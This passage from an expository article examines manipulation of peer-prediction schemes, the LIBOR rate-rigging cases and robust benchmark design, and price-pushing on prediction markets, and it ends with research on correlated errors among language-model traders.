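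This assumes that the owner had a separate experience for each account and that the organiser knows how many accounts the owner has. It also becomes very expensive once the sybils outnumber the honest reporters. The organiser removes the owner's reason to lie through extra accounts, but because payments in this model are never negative, the owner still has no reason to open fewer. In Lambert and colleagues' wagering pool, by contrast, the stakes made extra accounts pointless.

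*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a coalition must be before its members gain by lying under the original method of Miller and colleagues. In its example, 100 people are scored against each other with a quadratic rule, and each receives the average of their scores against the other 99. Two thirds of experiences are good. Someone who had a good experience expects 80% of the others to have had a good one too, and someone who had a bad experience expects 60% to have had a bad one too.

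If everyone is honest, each person expects a score of 0.627. A colluder who always reports "good" scores 0.92 against each fellow colluder and an average of 0.52 against each honest person, so each member of a group of 40 colluders earns about 0.678. The smallest profitable group has 28 members (the paper's text gives 27, but its formula implies 28). More cautious colluders, who refuse any plan that would leave them worse off after a bad experience, need a group of 45. A group that always reports "bad" needs 81 members.

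These thresholds grow in proportion to the number of participants, so recruiting more honest people makes collusion harder. However, where accounts are easy to create, one person could act as all 28 colluders.

The same reasoning applies to the first-word convention under the many-task rule. A grader who follows the convention averages 0.5 against other followers and 0 against honest graders, compared with 0.205 for honesty. The many-task rule makes constant answers worthless, but among 100 graders, a group of 42 is enough to make the first-word convention profitable.

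### Graders who see more than they can report

Most of this theory assumes that a grader's impression is as simple as the answer on the form. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) instead model each grader's impression as a number equal to the essay's quality plus personal noise, both drawn from a standard bell curve. The organiser announces a cut-off, and graders are supposed to answer "good" for any impression above it.

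Under simple matching, graders soon stop using the cut-off honestly. Suppose the cut-off is 0.1 and a grader's impression is 0.11. The grader should answer "good", but thinks there is only a 48% chance that another grader's impression is above 0.1, and so answers "bad". Once graders near the cut-off do this, the effective cut-off rises, perhaps to 0.13, and graders just above the new one have the same reason to answer "bad". Eventually everyone answers "bad" to everything. The only cut-off that works is exactly 0, and even there the slightest error starts the same process. If graders could see only "good" or "bad", honesty would have been an equilibrium for a range of cut-offs.

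The many-task rule does much better. Under the same assumptions, graders drift towards a cut-off of 0 wherever they start, and the constant answers are unstable. But the organiser cannot choose any other cut-off, so half the essays must fail even if the teacher thinks nearly all of them deserve to pass. Frongillo and colleagues found the same limitation in two more elaborate rules. They suggest asking graders for a finer judgement, such as low, medium or high, and converting it to a pass or fail afterwards, which gives the organiser more cut-offs to choose from.

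Another common assumption is that graders care only about their average score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that a student who grades classmates' work may care about getting an A for the grading rather than the exact score. A dishonest strategy with a lower average score might still give the student a better chance of reaching the threshold for an A, much as extreme forecasts can win a contest with a single prize. One remedy is to use the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize, as in the lottery of Witkowski and colleagues. This restores the incentive to be honest, but the added randomness makes the reward a less accurate measure of the grader's effort.

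For yes-or-no questions, Zhang and colleagues propose fixing in advance how many answers of each kind a grader may give. If a grader answers "good" too often, the organiser changes some of those answers to "bad" at random. This removes the incentive to overuse the more common answer. It would not stop graders from basing their answers on a feature they can all see, if that feature happens to split the items in the required proportion.

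### Experiments with people

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on whether people settle on the honest equilibrium. They had 1,988 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, play 861 games. In the game's story, children all visit the same house on Halloween, which is equally likely to be either of two houses. Each child privately receives one sweet, which is M&M's 20% of the time at one house and 70% of the time at the other, and gummy bears otherwise. A clown then pays the children according to what they claim to have received.

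Players earned $1 for taking part, plus their average reward over 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk to one another, but they saw a summary of the other players' earlier claims. The instructions made clear that they could claim either sweet and that the clown had no way to check.

| Payment rule | Reward if all are honest | Reward if all claim the same sweet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on M&M's pays more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | All claimed M&M's by the end of about 46% of games |
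| Three players, matching on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | All claimed gummy bears by the end of 36% of games |
| Four players, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
| Four players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
| One player, flat payment | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

In the first two versions, players settled on honesty in about 5% of games or fewer. When the two sweets paid equally well, players tended to choose gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and many said in the exit survey that they did so deliberately. The four-player versions used the kind of rule that Jurca and Faltings had designed to prevent collusion. This stopped players from settling on a single answer, but it did not make most of them honest. Only 20% of players in the third version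 and 16% in the fourth were honest throughout, and more than half of all players in the third version answered almost at random.

The comparison with flat pay is imperfect because the players on flat pay played alone, with nobody to coordinate with and no claims to watch. Honesty also took little effort, since each player only had to name the sweet on the screen. Flat pay gives people no reason to do more demanding work, such as reading a long essay. Kong and colleagues add that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, which a real organiser would have every reason to do. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude only that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour.

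Results have been more favourable where honest answers take more effort or candour. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe an anonymous survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices under the Bayesian truth serum, a related method that also asks people to predict how others will answer. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) describes an experiment in an artificial-intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, in which students graded one another's quizzes for extra credit. Students who earned credit under a peer-prediction rule graded more accurately than those under the comparison schemes.

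Burrell and Schoenebeck's tests suggest that such a rule may still reward the wrong students. They applied a range of rules to simulated classes and to four semesters of real peer grading, and most payments were a poor guide to who had graded well. The rules whose payments best reflected grading quality were also among the easiest to exploit. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some rules better at reflecting grading quality and harder to exploit. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, studied three million peer assessments from the online-course provider edX. According to Burrell and Schoenebeck, this study showed that some of the theory's usual assumptions about how graders' opinions are related probably fail in peer assessment, especially when graders can choose from many possible marks.

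## LIBOR: an interest rate set by banks that traded on it

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a set of interest rates based on banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. As with restaurant reviews, nobody could look up the right answers. The banks made or lost money on contracts whose payments depended on the average estimate, but the organiser didn't pay them for the estimates themselves, whether or not they matched.

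Every working day the British Bankers' Association, a trade body, asked each bank on a panel what rate it could borrow at from other banks just before 11 a.m. The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), which fined Barclays £59.5 million, describes the British regulator's understanding of the calculation. Until February 2011, sixteen banks supplied the dollar estimates. For each length of loan, the data company Thomson Reuters dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for euros, came from a panel of at least 40 banks, and its calculation left out the top and bottom 15%. Each bank's estimate became public along with the average.

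The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) to UBS, a Swiss bank, put the total face value of contracts tied to LIBOR at $500 trillion or more. Many were interest rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays whatever LIBOR turns out to be. A trader who receives LIBOR gains from a rise in the rate, and one who pays it gains from a fall:

gain or loss = agreed sum × change in the rate × length of the loan in years

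In March 2006 a Barclays trader told the employee who submitted the bank's estimate that about $80 billion of the desk's contracts depended on the following Monday's three-month rate. A change of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) was worth $2 million to the desk. That Monday the submitter wrote, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% instead of 4.91%. If Barclays was among the middle eight banks, this lowered the published rate by an eighth of a basis point, which was worth $250,000 to the desk.

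### Two ways to move the rate

Traders who wanted a favourable submission most often asked their own bank's submitter. The regulator counted at least 173 such requests at Barclays for dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009. At UBS it found more than 800 for yen LIBOR alone. Until late 2009, UBS let some of its traders make the submissions, and these traders routinely rounded the Swiss franc estimates by a quarter to half a basis point in the bank's favour. After UBS separated the two jobs, traders kept making requests but disguised them as comments on market conditions.

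Traders also tried to move other banks' estimates. Barclays' traders made at least 63 requests to traders elsewhere, 56 of them about EURIBOR. One Barclays trader built up a position that would profit from a low three-month rate on 19 March 2007, when many futures contracts were due to settle. The trader enlisted traders at several other panel banks, and later wrote, "The trick is you must not do this alone". The trader also contacted a colleague who was bidding for three-month loans, and Barclays then stopped bidding. Less demand for loans could lead even an honest submitter at another bank to give a lower estimate.

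One UBS trader made more than 80 requests to people at four other banks, and rewarded some of them with trades arranged so that both sides would profit from the same movement in the rate. UBS traders also sent more than 1,000 requests to brokers, who arranged loans between banks and were in regular contact with the panel. UBS rewarded brokers at one firm with more than £170,000 in fees, generated by at least nine pairs of trades that cancelled out and had no other purpose.

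### What trimming prevents

If the sixteen honest estimates are 1 through 16 basis points, the middle eight run from 5 to 12 and average 8.5. If the bank at 8 submits 20 instead, its estimate becomes one of the four highest, which are excluded, and the bank at 13 joins the middle eight. The average rises by five eighths of a basis point, to 9.125. Any submission of 13 or more would have the same effect. This explains why some Barclays traders asked the submitter to get the bank "kicked out" of the calculation.

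If the banks at 6, 7 and 8 all submit 20, the estimates of 13, 14 and 15 replace theirs in the average, which rises by 2.625 to 11.125. This is more than four times the shift one bank achieved alone, because each additional false report brings a higher honest estimate into the average.

| Dishonest submissions | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Bank at 8 submits 9 | 8.56 | 8.625 | 9 |
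| Bank at 8 submits 20 | 9.25 | 9.125 | 9.5 |
| Bank at 8 submits 100 | 14.25 | 9.125 | 9.5 |
| Banks at 6, 7 and 8 submit 20 | 10.94 | 11.125 | 11.5 |
| Banks at 6, 7 and 8 submit 100 | 25.94 | 11.125 | 11.5 |
| Banks at 4 to 8 submit 100 | 37.88 | 23.875 | 13.5 |

Trimming therefore limits the damage from extreme lies by up to four banks. With five liars, one false figure stays in the average and can distort it without limit. The median, halfway between the eighth and ninth estimates, limits the damage from up to seven liars. It still fails if someone can cheaply supply many of the reports, which is why some online networks weight each report by its reporter's stake.

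Trimming did not help against the small lies that the regulator documented. One Barclays submitter admitted to moving the bank's figures by one or two basis points to suit the traders. When a bank in the middle of the panel does this, the trimmed mean moves twice as far as the plain mean, because it averages eight estimates instead of sixteen, and the median can move even further.

*Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) shows that the best formula depends on what manipulation costs. The paper judges a benchmark by the least a manipulator must spend to bring it to a chosen level. If the cost of moving a price rises ever more steeply with the size of the move, the cheapest way to shift a plain mean is to move every price by the same small amount. That would shift any reasonable benchmark equally, so no other formula does better than the mean. If moving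 a price costs the same regardless of distance, a manipulator can shift the mean cheaply by moving a few prices a long way, and the median is the best defence.

A trimmed mean is best when manipulators are deterred by both the number of reports they must change and the size of the changes, at least in the case that Hernando-Veciana could solve, where all the honest prices are equal. Both deterrents probably mattered for LIBOR, because a trader had to recruit each additional bank and bigger distortions were more likely to arouse suspicion. One UBS trader planned to move the bank's submissions in "small drops" to avoid that suspicion. By this reasoning, LIBOR's trimmed mean was a sensible choice, and the greater weakness was that the people supplying the numbers stood to gain or lose money from them.

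### Evidence in the submissions

The Financial Services Authority checked whether Barclays' submitters did what traders asked. For 111 requests about dollar LIBOR, it compared the bank's submission that day with the previous day's. It also compared the bank's rank within the panel, since a submission may fall only because all interest rates are falling. About 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% were inconsistent and the rest were unclear. For 42 requests about EURIBOR, 86% were consistent.

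The figures for 19 February 2007 are especially hard to attribute to chance. That day a trader asked for a low one-month rate, a high three-month rate and a low six-month rate. The number of banks submitting lower rates than Barclays fell from eleven to none for one month and from two to none for six months. For three months, the number submitting higher rates fell from 26 to one. A general movement in interest rates is unlikely to have produced that pattern.

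The 70% is harder to interpret, because the regulator gave no comparable figure for days without a request. Some traders may have asked for a rate that the submitter would have chosen anyway. The comparison also covers only what Barclays submitted, not how far the published rate moved. The regulator concluded only that there was a risk that the published rates would be manipulated.

During the financial crisis, the banks had another reason to misreport. From September 2007, journalists treated a high estimate as a sign that a bank was in trouble, and Barclays' managers told submitters not to stand out. On 29 November 2007, a submitter wanted to submit 5.50% for one-month dollar loans, when Barclays could see a market offer of 5.60%. Managers expected bad publicity because the next highest bank was 20 basis points lower, so Barclays submitted 5.30%. This distortion was much larger than those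 made for traders. It also needed no collusion, since every bank had the same reason to stay close to the others, and trimming cannot remove an error that the whole panel shares.

Such understatement, known as lowballing, is difficult to detect from the numbers alone. Even while Barclays was lowering its three-month dollar estimates, they were among the highest four, or tied with them, on 89% of occasions between September 2007 and the end of 2008, so a search for suspiciously low submissions would have missed them. While a bank stays among the top four, lowering its estimate doesn't change the average. There were also few real transactions to compare with the estimates, because few banks were lending to one another for longer than overnight. In a 2013 report on what the regulator had known about lowballing, the Financial Services Authority's internal auditors found that the dislocation of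 the period reflected market conditions and would have occurred without lowballing, so a gap between LIBOR and other interest rates is weak evidence of false submissions.

### The criminal convictions

English juries convicted two men of conspiracy to defraud: Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, over LIBOR in 2015, and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, over EURIBOR in 2019. Hayes received 14 years in prison, which an appeal court reduced to 11, and Palombo received four. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions because the trial judges had misdirected the juries (*R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, 2025).

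The judge at Hayes' trial had told the jury that a submission could not, as a matter of law, be genuine or honest if the bank had considered its trading advantage at all. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a bank's borrowing cost was a matter of opinion and a submitter often had to choose from a range of rates, any of which could be a true answer. A submission was false only if it did not represent the submitter's genuine opinion. A jury could infer from a trading motive that the opinion wasn't genuine, but the judge could not decide that for them.

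The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, so its decision was not a finding that he was innocent. Hayes admitted trying to get submitters to choose helpful numbers within the range, but denied asking for numbers they did not believe. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) announced that prosecutors would not seek a retrial.

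On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more men, all formerly of Barclays according to Associated Press' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026). In *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders' convictions are quashed* (2026), the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which had sent the cases back to court, said it had found nothing to distinguish them from those of Hayes and Palombo. Two days later the court also quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty, and said it would give its reasons later, according to Harris-Davison's *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (2026).

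The ruling leaves designers of similar benchmarks with a problem, because a bank with several honest answers to choose from can pick the most profitable one without lying. Punishing lies does not remove that temptation. The Barclays submitter who adjusted figures for traders still thought the bank could have borrowed at the rates submitted. The regulator had taken the stricter view that LIBOR's definition did not allow banks to consider their trading positions at all.

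### Noise against manipulation

In 2013 an international group of securities regulators called for benchmarks to be based on actual transactions instead of judgement alone. Such benchmarks are more expensive to manipulate, because a trader has to make a real deal at a bad price. *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) studies how an administrator should weight these deals. In its model, each price is a noisy signal of the true value, and some traders stand to profit from distorting prices. The administrator chooses the weights that minimise the benchmark's average squared error, taking into account how traders will respond to them. Duffie and Dworczak described an early version of the model in the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014).

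The administrator usually cannot stop manipulation completely, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that the benchmark is the average rate on twenty three-month loans of $1 billion each, and that a trader has $80 billion of contracts tied to it. Paying one basis point too much on one of the loans costs the trader $25,000, but it raises the benchmark by a twentieth of a basis point, which is worth $100,000. To remove the temptation, the administrator would have to give that loan a weight of no more than 1.25%. Because any of the twenty loans might be the trader's, the same limit would have to apply to all of them, and the weights would then add up to at most 25% instead of the required 100%.

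Duffie and Dworczak found that preventing all manipulation, where possible, would make the benchmark less accurate. Suppose there are 25 loans, each with a typical random error of 2 basis points. Averaging all of them reduces the typical error to 0.4 basis points. If deterring manipulation required using only the four largest loans, the typical error would be 1 basis point. Using all 25 would be more accurate even if manipulation shifted the result by half a basis point, since the combined error would be about 0.64 basis points.

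The recommended weighting gives small deals almost no weight because they cost very little to distort. In the example, a $10 million loan would get a weight of at most 0.0125%. Weight rises with deal size but levels off for the largest deals, which may come from traders with especially strong reasons to manipulate.

If a deal's weight levels off as its size grows, a trader could split a $5 billion loan into five loans of $1 billion and perhaps gain several times the influence. Duffie and Dworczak showed in an earlier version of the paper that, if the administrator cannot detect or deter splitting, the best linear unbiased benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, in which each deal counts in proportion to its size. Lambert and colleagues' wagering pool similarly weights each report by the stake behind it.

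Jarrow and Li (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about volume weighting. In their model, a large trader deals in both the assets and the contracts tied to them, and can hide its trades among others'. Volume weighting gives this trader more influence over the index and encourages manipulation, while equal weighting discourages it. The best weights therefore depend on whether the greater danger is a trader who splits deals or one whose large deals go unnoticed.

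### Rates based on transactions

The reformers could not replace each bank's three-month estimate with the rate on its latest three-month loan, because banks made too few such loans. The panels were also shrinking. Before the first reports of manipulation, 44 banks contributed to EURIBOR. By 2014, 18 of them had left, which gave each remaining bank more influence over the average. An administrator can reduce the effect of any one deal by averaging over a longer period or including more kinds of loan, as the World Economic Forum article suggests.

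The main successors to LIBOR use overnight loans, which are far more plentiful. For dollars, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) since 2018. It is the volume-weighted median of the rates on overnight loans backed by US government debt. For sterling, the Bank of England's SONIA rate is a volume-weighted average of the rates on unsecured overnight loans, excluding the highest and lowest quarters by volume. The last panel-based dollar LIBOR rates ended in June 2023. The new rates are much harder to influence, but they don't measure what a bank pays to borrow from another bank for several months, as LIBOR was meant to.

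## Attempts to push the price of a prediction market

In a prediction market, people bet on events by trading contracts. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain by buying below 70 cents, and someone who thinks it is 50% expects to gain by selling above 50 cents. The price settles where purchases and sales balance, and people usually read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

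Some people care about a contract's price for reasons other than trading profit. A candidate whose price rises may look like a winner to donors and voters. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a hypothetical actor whose salary depends on a market's forecast of box-office sales. Like the traders who tried to move LIBOR, these people may accept a loss in one place to gain more in another. Buying the contract changes its price but not its eventual payout, whereas moving the Bitcoin price that settles a bet, or swaying a vote on a disputed result, can change the payout.

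### The cost of moving a price

Manifold, a website where users create their own prediction markets, sets prices with a formula, which Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) describe in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* An automated dealer holds a stock of "yes" shares, which pay 1 if the event happens, and "no" shares, which pay 1 if it doesn't. In the basic version,

price of a yes share = no shares held / all shares held

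and each trade must leave the product of the two stocks unchanged.

Suppose the dealer holds 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, so the price is 50%. A buyer pays 106. The dealer turns this into 106 yes shares and 106 no shares, then gives the buyer 201 yes shares, which brings the product of the dealer's two holdings back to a million. The price is now 55%. If the true probability is 50%, the buyer's shares are worth about 100.5 on average, so the buyer loses about 5 on average. A second trader who buys enough no shares to bring the price back to 50% gains the same amount on average.

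| Price pushed from 50% to | Buyer pays | Buyer's expected loss | Second trader pays to correct it | Second trader's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 106 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 60% | 225 | 21 | 184 | 11% |
| 70% | 528 | 91 | 345 | 26% |

The expected loss from pushing the price grows roughly with the square of the push, so a small push costs very little. If someone gains 2 for every percentage point the price rises, and nobody corrects the price, they do best to push it up by about 5 points, gaining 10 and losing 5. Other traders have little reason to correct such a small error, especially if they must wait months to be paid.

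### How a manipulator could improve accuracy

Other traders gain the money that a manipulator loses. Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* that this money can attract people who know more about the event, making the price more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

Hanson and Oprea adapt a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which dealers set the price after seeing only the total of everyone's orders, so they can't tell which orders come from informed traders. Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target, and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the price and the target. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its expected value.

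A predictable push has no effect in this model. If dealers expect a candidate's supporter to buy 20 shares, they learn nothing from an excess of 20 purchases. Only the unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading matters, and it acts as noise, meaning orders unrelated to whether the event will happen.

Noise makes orders harder to interpret, but it also hides informed traders, who can bet more before the price moves against them. In Kyle's original model, which has one informed trader, these two effects cancel exactly, so the price removes half of the initial uncertainty (measured as variance) regardless of how much noise there is. The informed trader's profit still grows in proportion to the noise.

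Accuracy improves when this profit draws in others. With N traders who all have the same information, a fraction 1/(N + 1) of the uncertainty remains, and each trader's profit is proportional to

noise / ((N + 1) × √N)

Suppose a lone informed trader would earn $500 and the information costs $230. Two traders would earn $236 each and three would earn $144 each, so two people buy the information and a third of the uncertainty remains. If a manipulator doubles the noise, three traders would earn $289 each and four would earn $200 each, so three people buy it and only a quarter of the uncertainty remains.

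*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, concludes that a real-money market should become more accurate as the number of wealthy interests known to want to manipulate it grows. This requires that other traders can learn more about the event, have enough money to trade on what they learn, earn enough extra profit to justify the effort, and know roughly how much manipulation to expect. Chen, Gao and colleagues showed that if traders are unsure whether another trader has an outside incentive, and that incentive could be large, that trader's trades may no longer reveal what the trader knows.

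### Laboratory markets

Two early experiments found that manipulators did no harm. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) used an asset with three possible values. Half the traders learned that one of the two wrong values could be ruled out, and the other half learned the same about the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price. According to Deck and colleagues, the other traders knew which way the traders with bonuses were pushing the price and adjusted for it.

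In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could not trade and had to guess the asset's value by watching the market. Some traders earned a bonus if observers guessed a particular value. These traders tried to distort prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

The theory predicts that manipulators can make prices more accurate, but the 2006 experiment found only that they did not make prices less accurate. The experiment also could not test the theory's main mechanism, in which traders respond to higher profits by learning more, because the experimenters supplied all the information. Hanson's blog post nonetheless cites the experiment as confirmation of the theory.

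Deck and colleagues designed a harsher test. Eight traders each received a private hint, correct two thirds of the time, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. In 16 of the 20 rounds, they faced a manipulator who knew the true value and held a third of all the cash. The manipulators were paid only according to how much observers invested in the wrong outcome, regardless of the manipulators' own trading profits or losses.

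In a session without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all eight hints was 0.69. In another, where traders had 50% more cash, it was 0.59. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, so observers could learn almost nothing from the price. Observers with no previous experience tended to invest in the wrong outcome.

The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers to buy or sell. The offers still open therefore contained some information, and the most successful observers relied on them. The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of their rounds, so having to bear their own losses might not have deterred them. However, Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to who took part.

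*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes 196 markets run over 14 sessions. Eight traders bet on which of three possibilities was true, and four "managers" then watched the prices and voted on a policy. In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who stood to gain if the managers chose a particular wrong policy but bore their own trading losses.

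Without manipulators, the true possibility had the highest price in over 90% of markets. With them, this fell to 75% when everyone knew that manipulators were present, and to 68% when the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of it. Knowing that manipulators were present therefore helped the other traders a little, as Hanson and Oprea's argument suggests, but their markets were still much less accurate than those without manipulators.

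Managers also lost out by suspecting manipulation in rounds where there was none. They knew only that there might be manipulators. Prices in these rounds were still a good guide to the truth, but managers were so reluctant to follow them that they gave up 37% of what they could have gained.

### Suspected attacks on real markets

Traders in laboratory experiments are usually students betting on abstract events for an hour or two. Traders in real markets are more knowledgeable, but an outsider rarely knows why somebody traded.

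*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) studied election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944. Party officials bet openly, and in 1916 bettors wagered $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the election campaigns spent. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 newspaper allegations that someone was deliberately distorting the odds, as well as others about sham bets and bluffs.

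In presidential races, the Democrat's price rose about 12 points when there were alleged attacks in that candidate's favour, then fell sharply after two days. When Rhode and Strumpf included state and city races, the effect seemed to last longer. Real news may have caused some of these movements, since a newspaper could mistake a well-informed bet for an attack.

On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the betting site TradeSports sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. Three minutes after the selling ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A 13-point drop the month before had taken about 45 minutes to disappear.

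If the October trader wanted publicity, the price's quick recovery may not have mattered. Rhode and Strumpf point out that the trader's investment of about $20,000 attracted coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

Rothschild and Sethi (2016), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, had much better data on the 2012 election, with two years of transactions by all 6,300 accounts in the presidential market on Intrade, another betting site. One trader made a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney in the period they examined and lost almost $4 million, according to PBS. The trader may have thought Romney was underpriced, may have been hedging a position held elsewhere, or may have wanted to distort the price, perhaps to help Romney's fundraising and turnout. Business Insider reported that Rothschild and Sethi leaned towards the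 last explanation but drew no definite conclusion.

In October 2024, a trader on Polymarket, a market where people bet with cryptocurrency, raised similar suspicions by betting about $30 million on Donald Trump. Trump won, and the trader made more than $40 million. The size of the bets was poor evidence of manipulation, since someone who simply expected Trump to win would also have bet heavily. The win doesn't establish the trader's motive either, because a manipulator who backs the winner also makes money. The Intrade trader might have been taken for a brilliant forecaster if Romney had won.

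### Random trades on real markets

In 2000, a researcher from the New York study made 11 random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. A digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index decided which presidential candidate to favour, so the researcher knew the trades contained no information. They totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in the university's presidential markets that year.

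On average, the trades raised the price by about 4% within half an hour. Half of the increase disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. Trades in the second half of the experiment had a larger effect, about 8%, and took a day to wear off.

The exchange offered two kinds of contract, one on who would win the most votes and one on the candidates' vote shares. When the experimenter traded only one kind, the price of the other barely moved, which suggests that other traders did not mistake the trade for news. But with just 11 trades in two closely related markets, a small lasting effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

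Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment was far larger. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bought enough yes shares in the first group to raise the price by 5 percentage points, bought enough no shares in the second to lower it by 5 points, and left the third alone. They then compared the average prices of the first two groups, adjusting for starting prices.

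| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups, in points | 95% confidence interval | Share of the gap undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | – | – |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

Most of the correction happened in the first week. The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already been decided, whose prices no longer depended on anyone's trades. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points.

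Prices were harder to push in busier markets. After a week, the gap was 4.9 points in markets with more trading than usual in the day before the experiment, and 8.1 in the others. It was 6.7 points in markets at or above the median number of traders, and 8.3 in the rest. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, the gap was 5.3 points, compared with 7.7 elsewhere, perhaps because traders could check the price against another forecast. Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so other differences between the markets may explain the results.

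Prices might not recover fully for two reasons. First, traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they may stop betting before they have undone the whole push. In a simulation, 11 traders with fixed beliefs undid only about 40% of a push from 50% to 55%. Second, traders may take the new price as evidence and change their minds. When the simulated traders adopted the market price as their own belief, the price did not recover at all.

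The stakes in the Manifold experiment were tiny. Users traded in Mana, a play currency they could buy with dollars or convert into charitable donations at 100 to the dollar, but could not cash out. To save money, Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where a 5-point push would cost more than 200 Mana, or $2. In a market at 50%, a trader who corrected such a push could expect to gain at most about ten cents. Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on profits large enough to make people seek out information, so this experiment tests it only weakly.

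The effect persisted when traders used real money. After Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at roughly one to one, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of them. They pushed prices by 4 points, in case a string of identical 5-point trades aroused suspicion. The initial gap of 8 points shrank substantially over six days, but prices remained higher in the group that they had pushed up.

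Correction seemed faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure, and these markets were also more active. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, traders undid 43% of the push in markets using the new currency and 51% in Mana markets, so the type of currency may have made little difference. The sums were still small, averaging $15.72 per trade.

The contrast with the earlier studies has several likely causes. With 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi could detect effects that a study of 11 trades could not. Traders in a presidential market can also consult polls and news, while many Manifold markets concern questions on which few other forecasts exist. And a price that falls from 54 to 10 in minutes is suspicious and very profitable to correct, whereas a change of 5 points looks like ordinary trading.

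A determined manipulator could probably have more effect than this experiment did, by trading repeatedly or posting persuasive comments. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on markets as large as Polymarket's presidential market. More traders watch such a market, but Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push there might last longer, because it would cost more to reverse and other traders might take the larger bet needed to move the price more seriously.

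A lasting error of 3 points does little harm to a forecast's accuracy and worsens its average score under the quadratic rule by only 0.0009. But someone whose reward depends on the price benefits from the full 3 points.

### Markets traded by language models

A prediction market's price is most likely to be accurate when traders make different mistakes, because they can then profit from one another's errors. Language models now trade on these markets too, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

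Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, set up markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between any two copies' errors averaged 0.70. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

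The result is about 1.4 for ten copies and cannot exceed 1/0.70, or about 1.43, however many copies join. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Markets with 5, 20 or 40 copies did no better.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards the kind of answers raters prefer. In Tulu 3, another model of the same size, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, so the results may exaggerate how often models err together. Results for small models also may not hold for today's much stronger ones.

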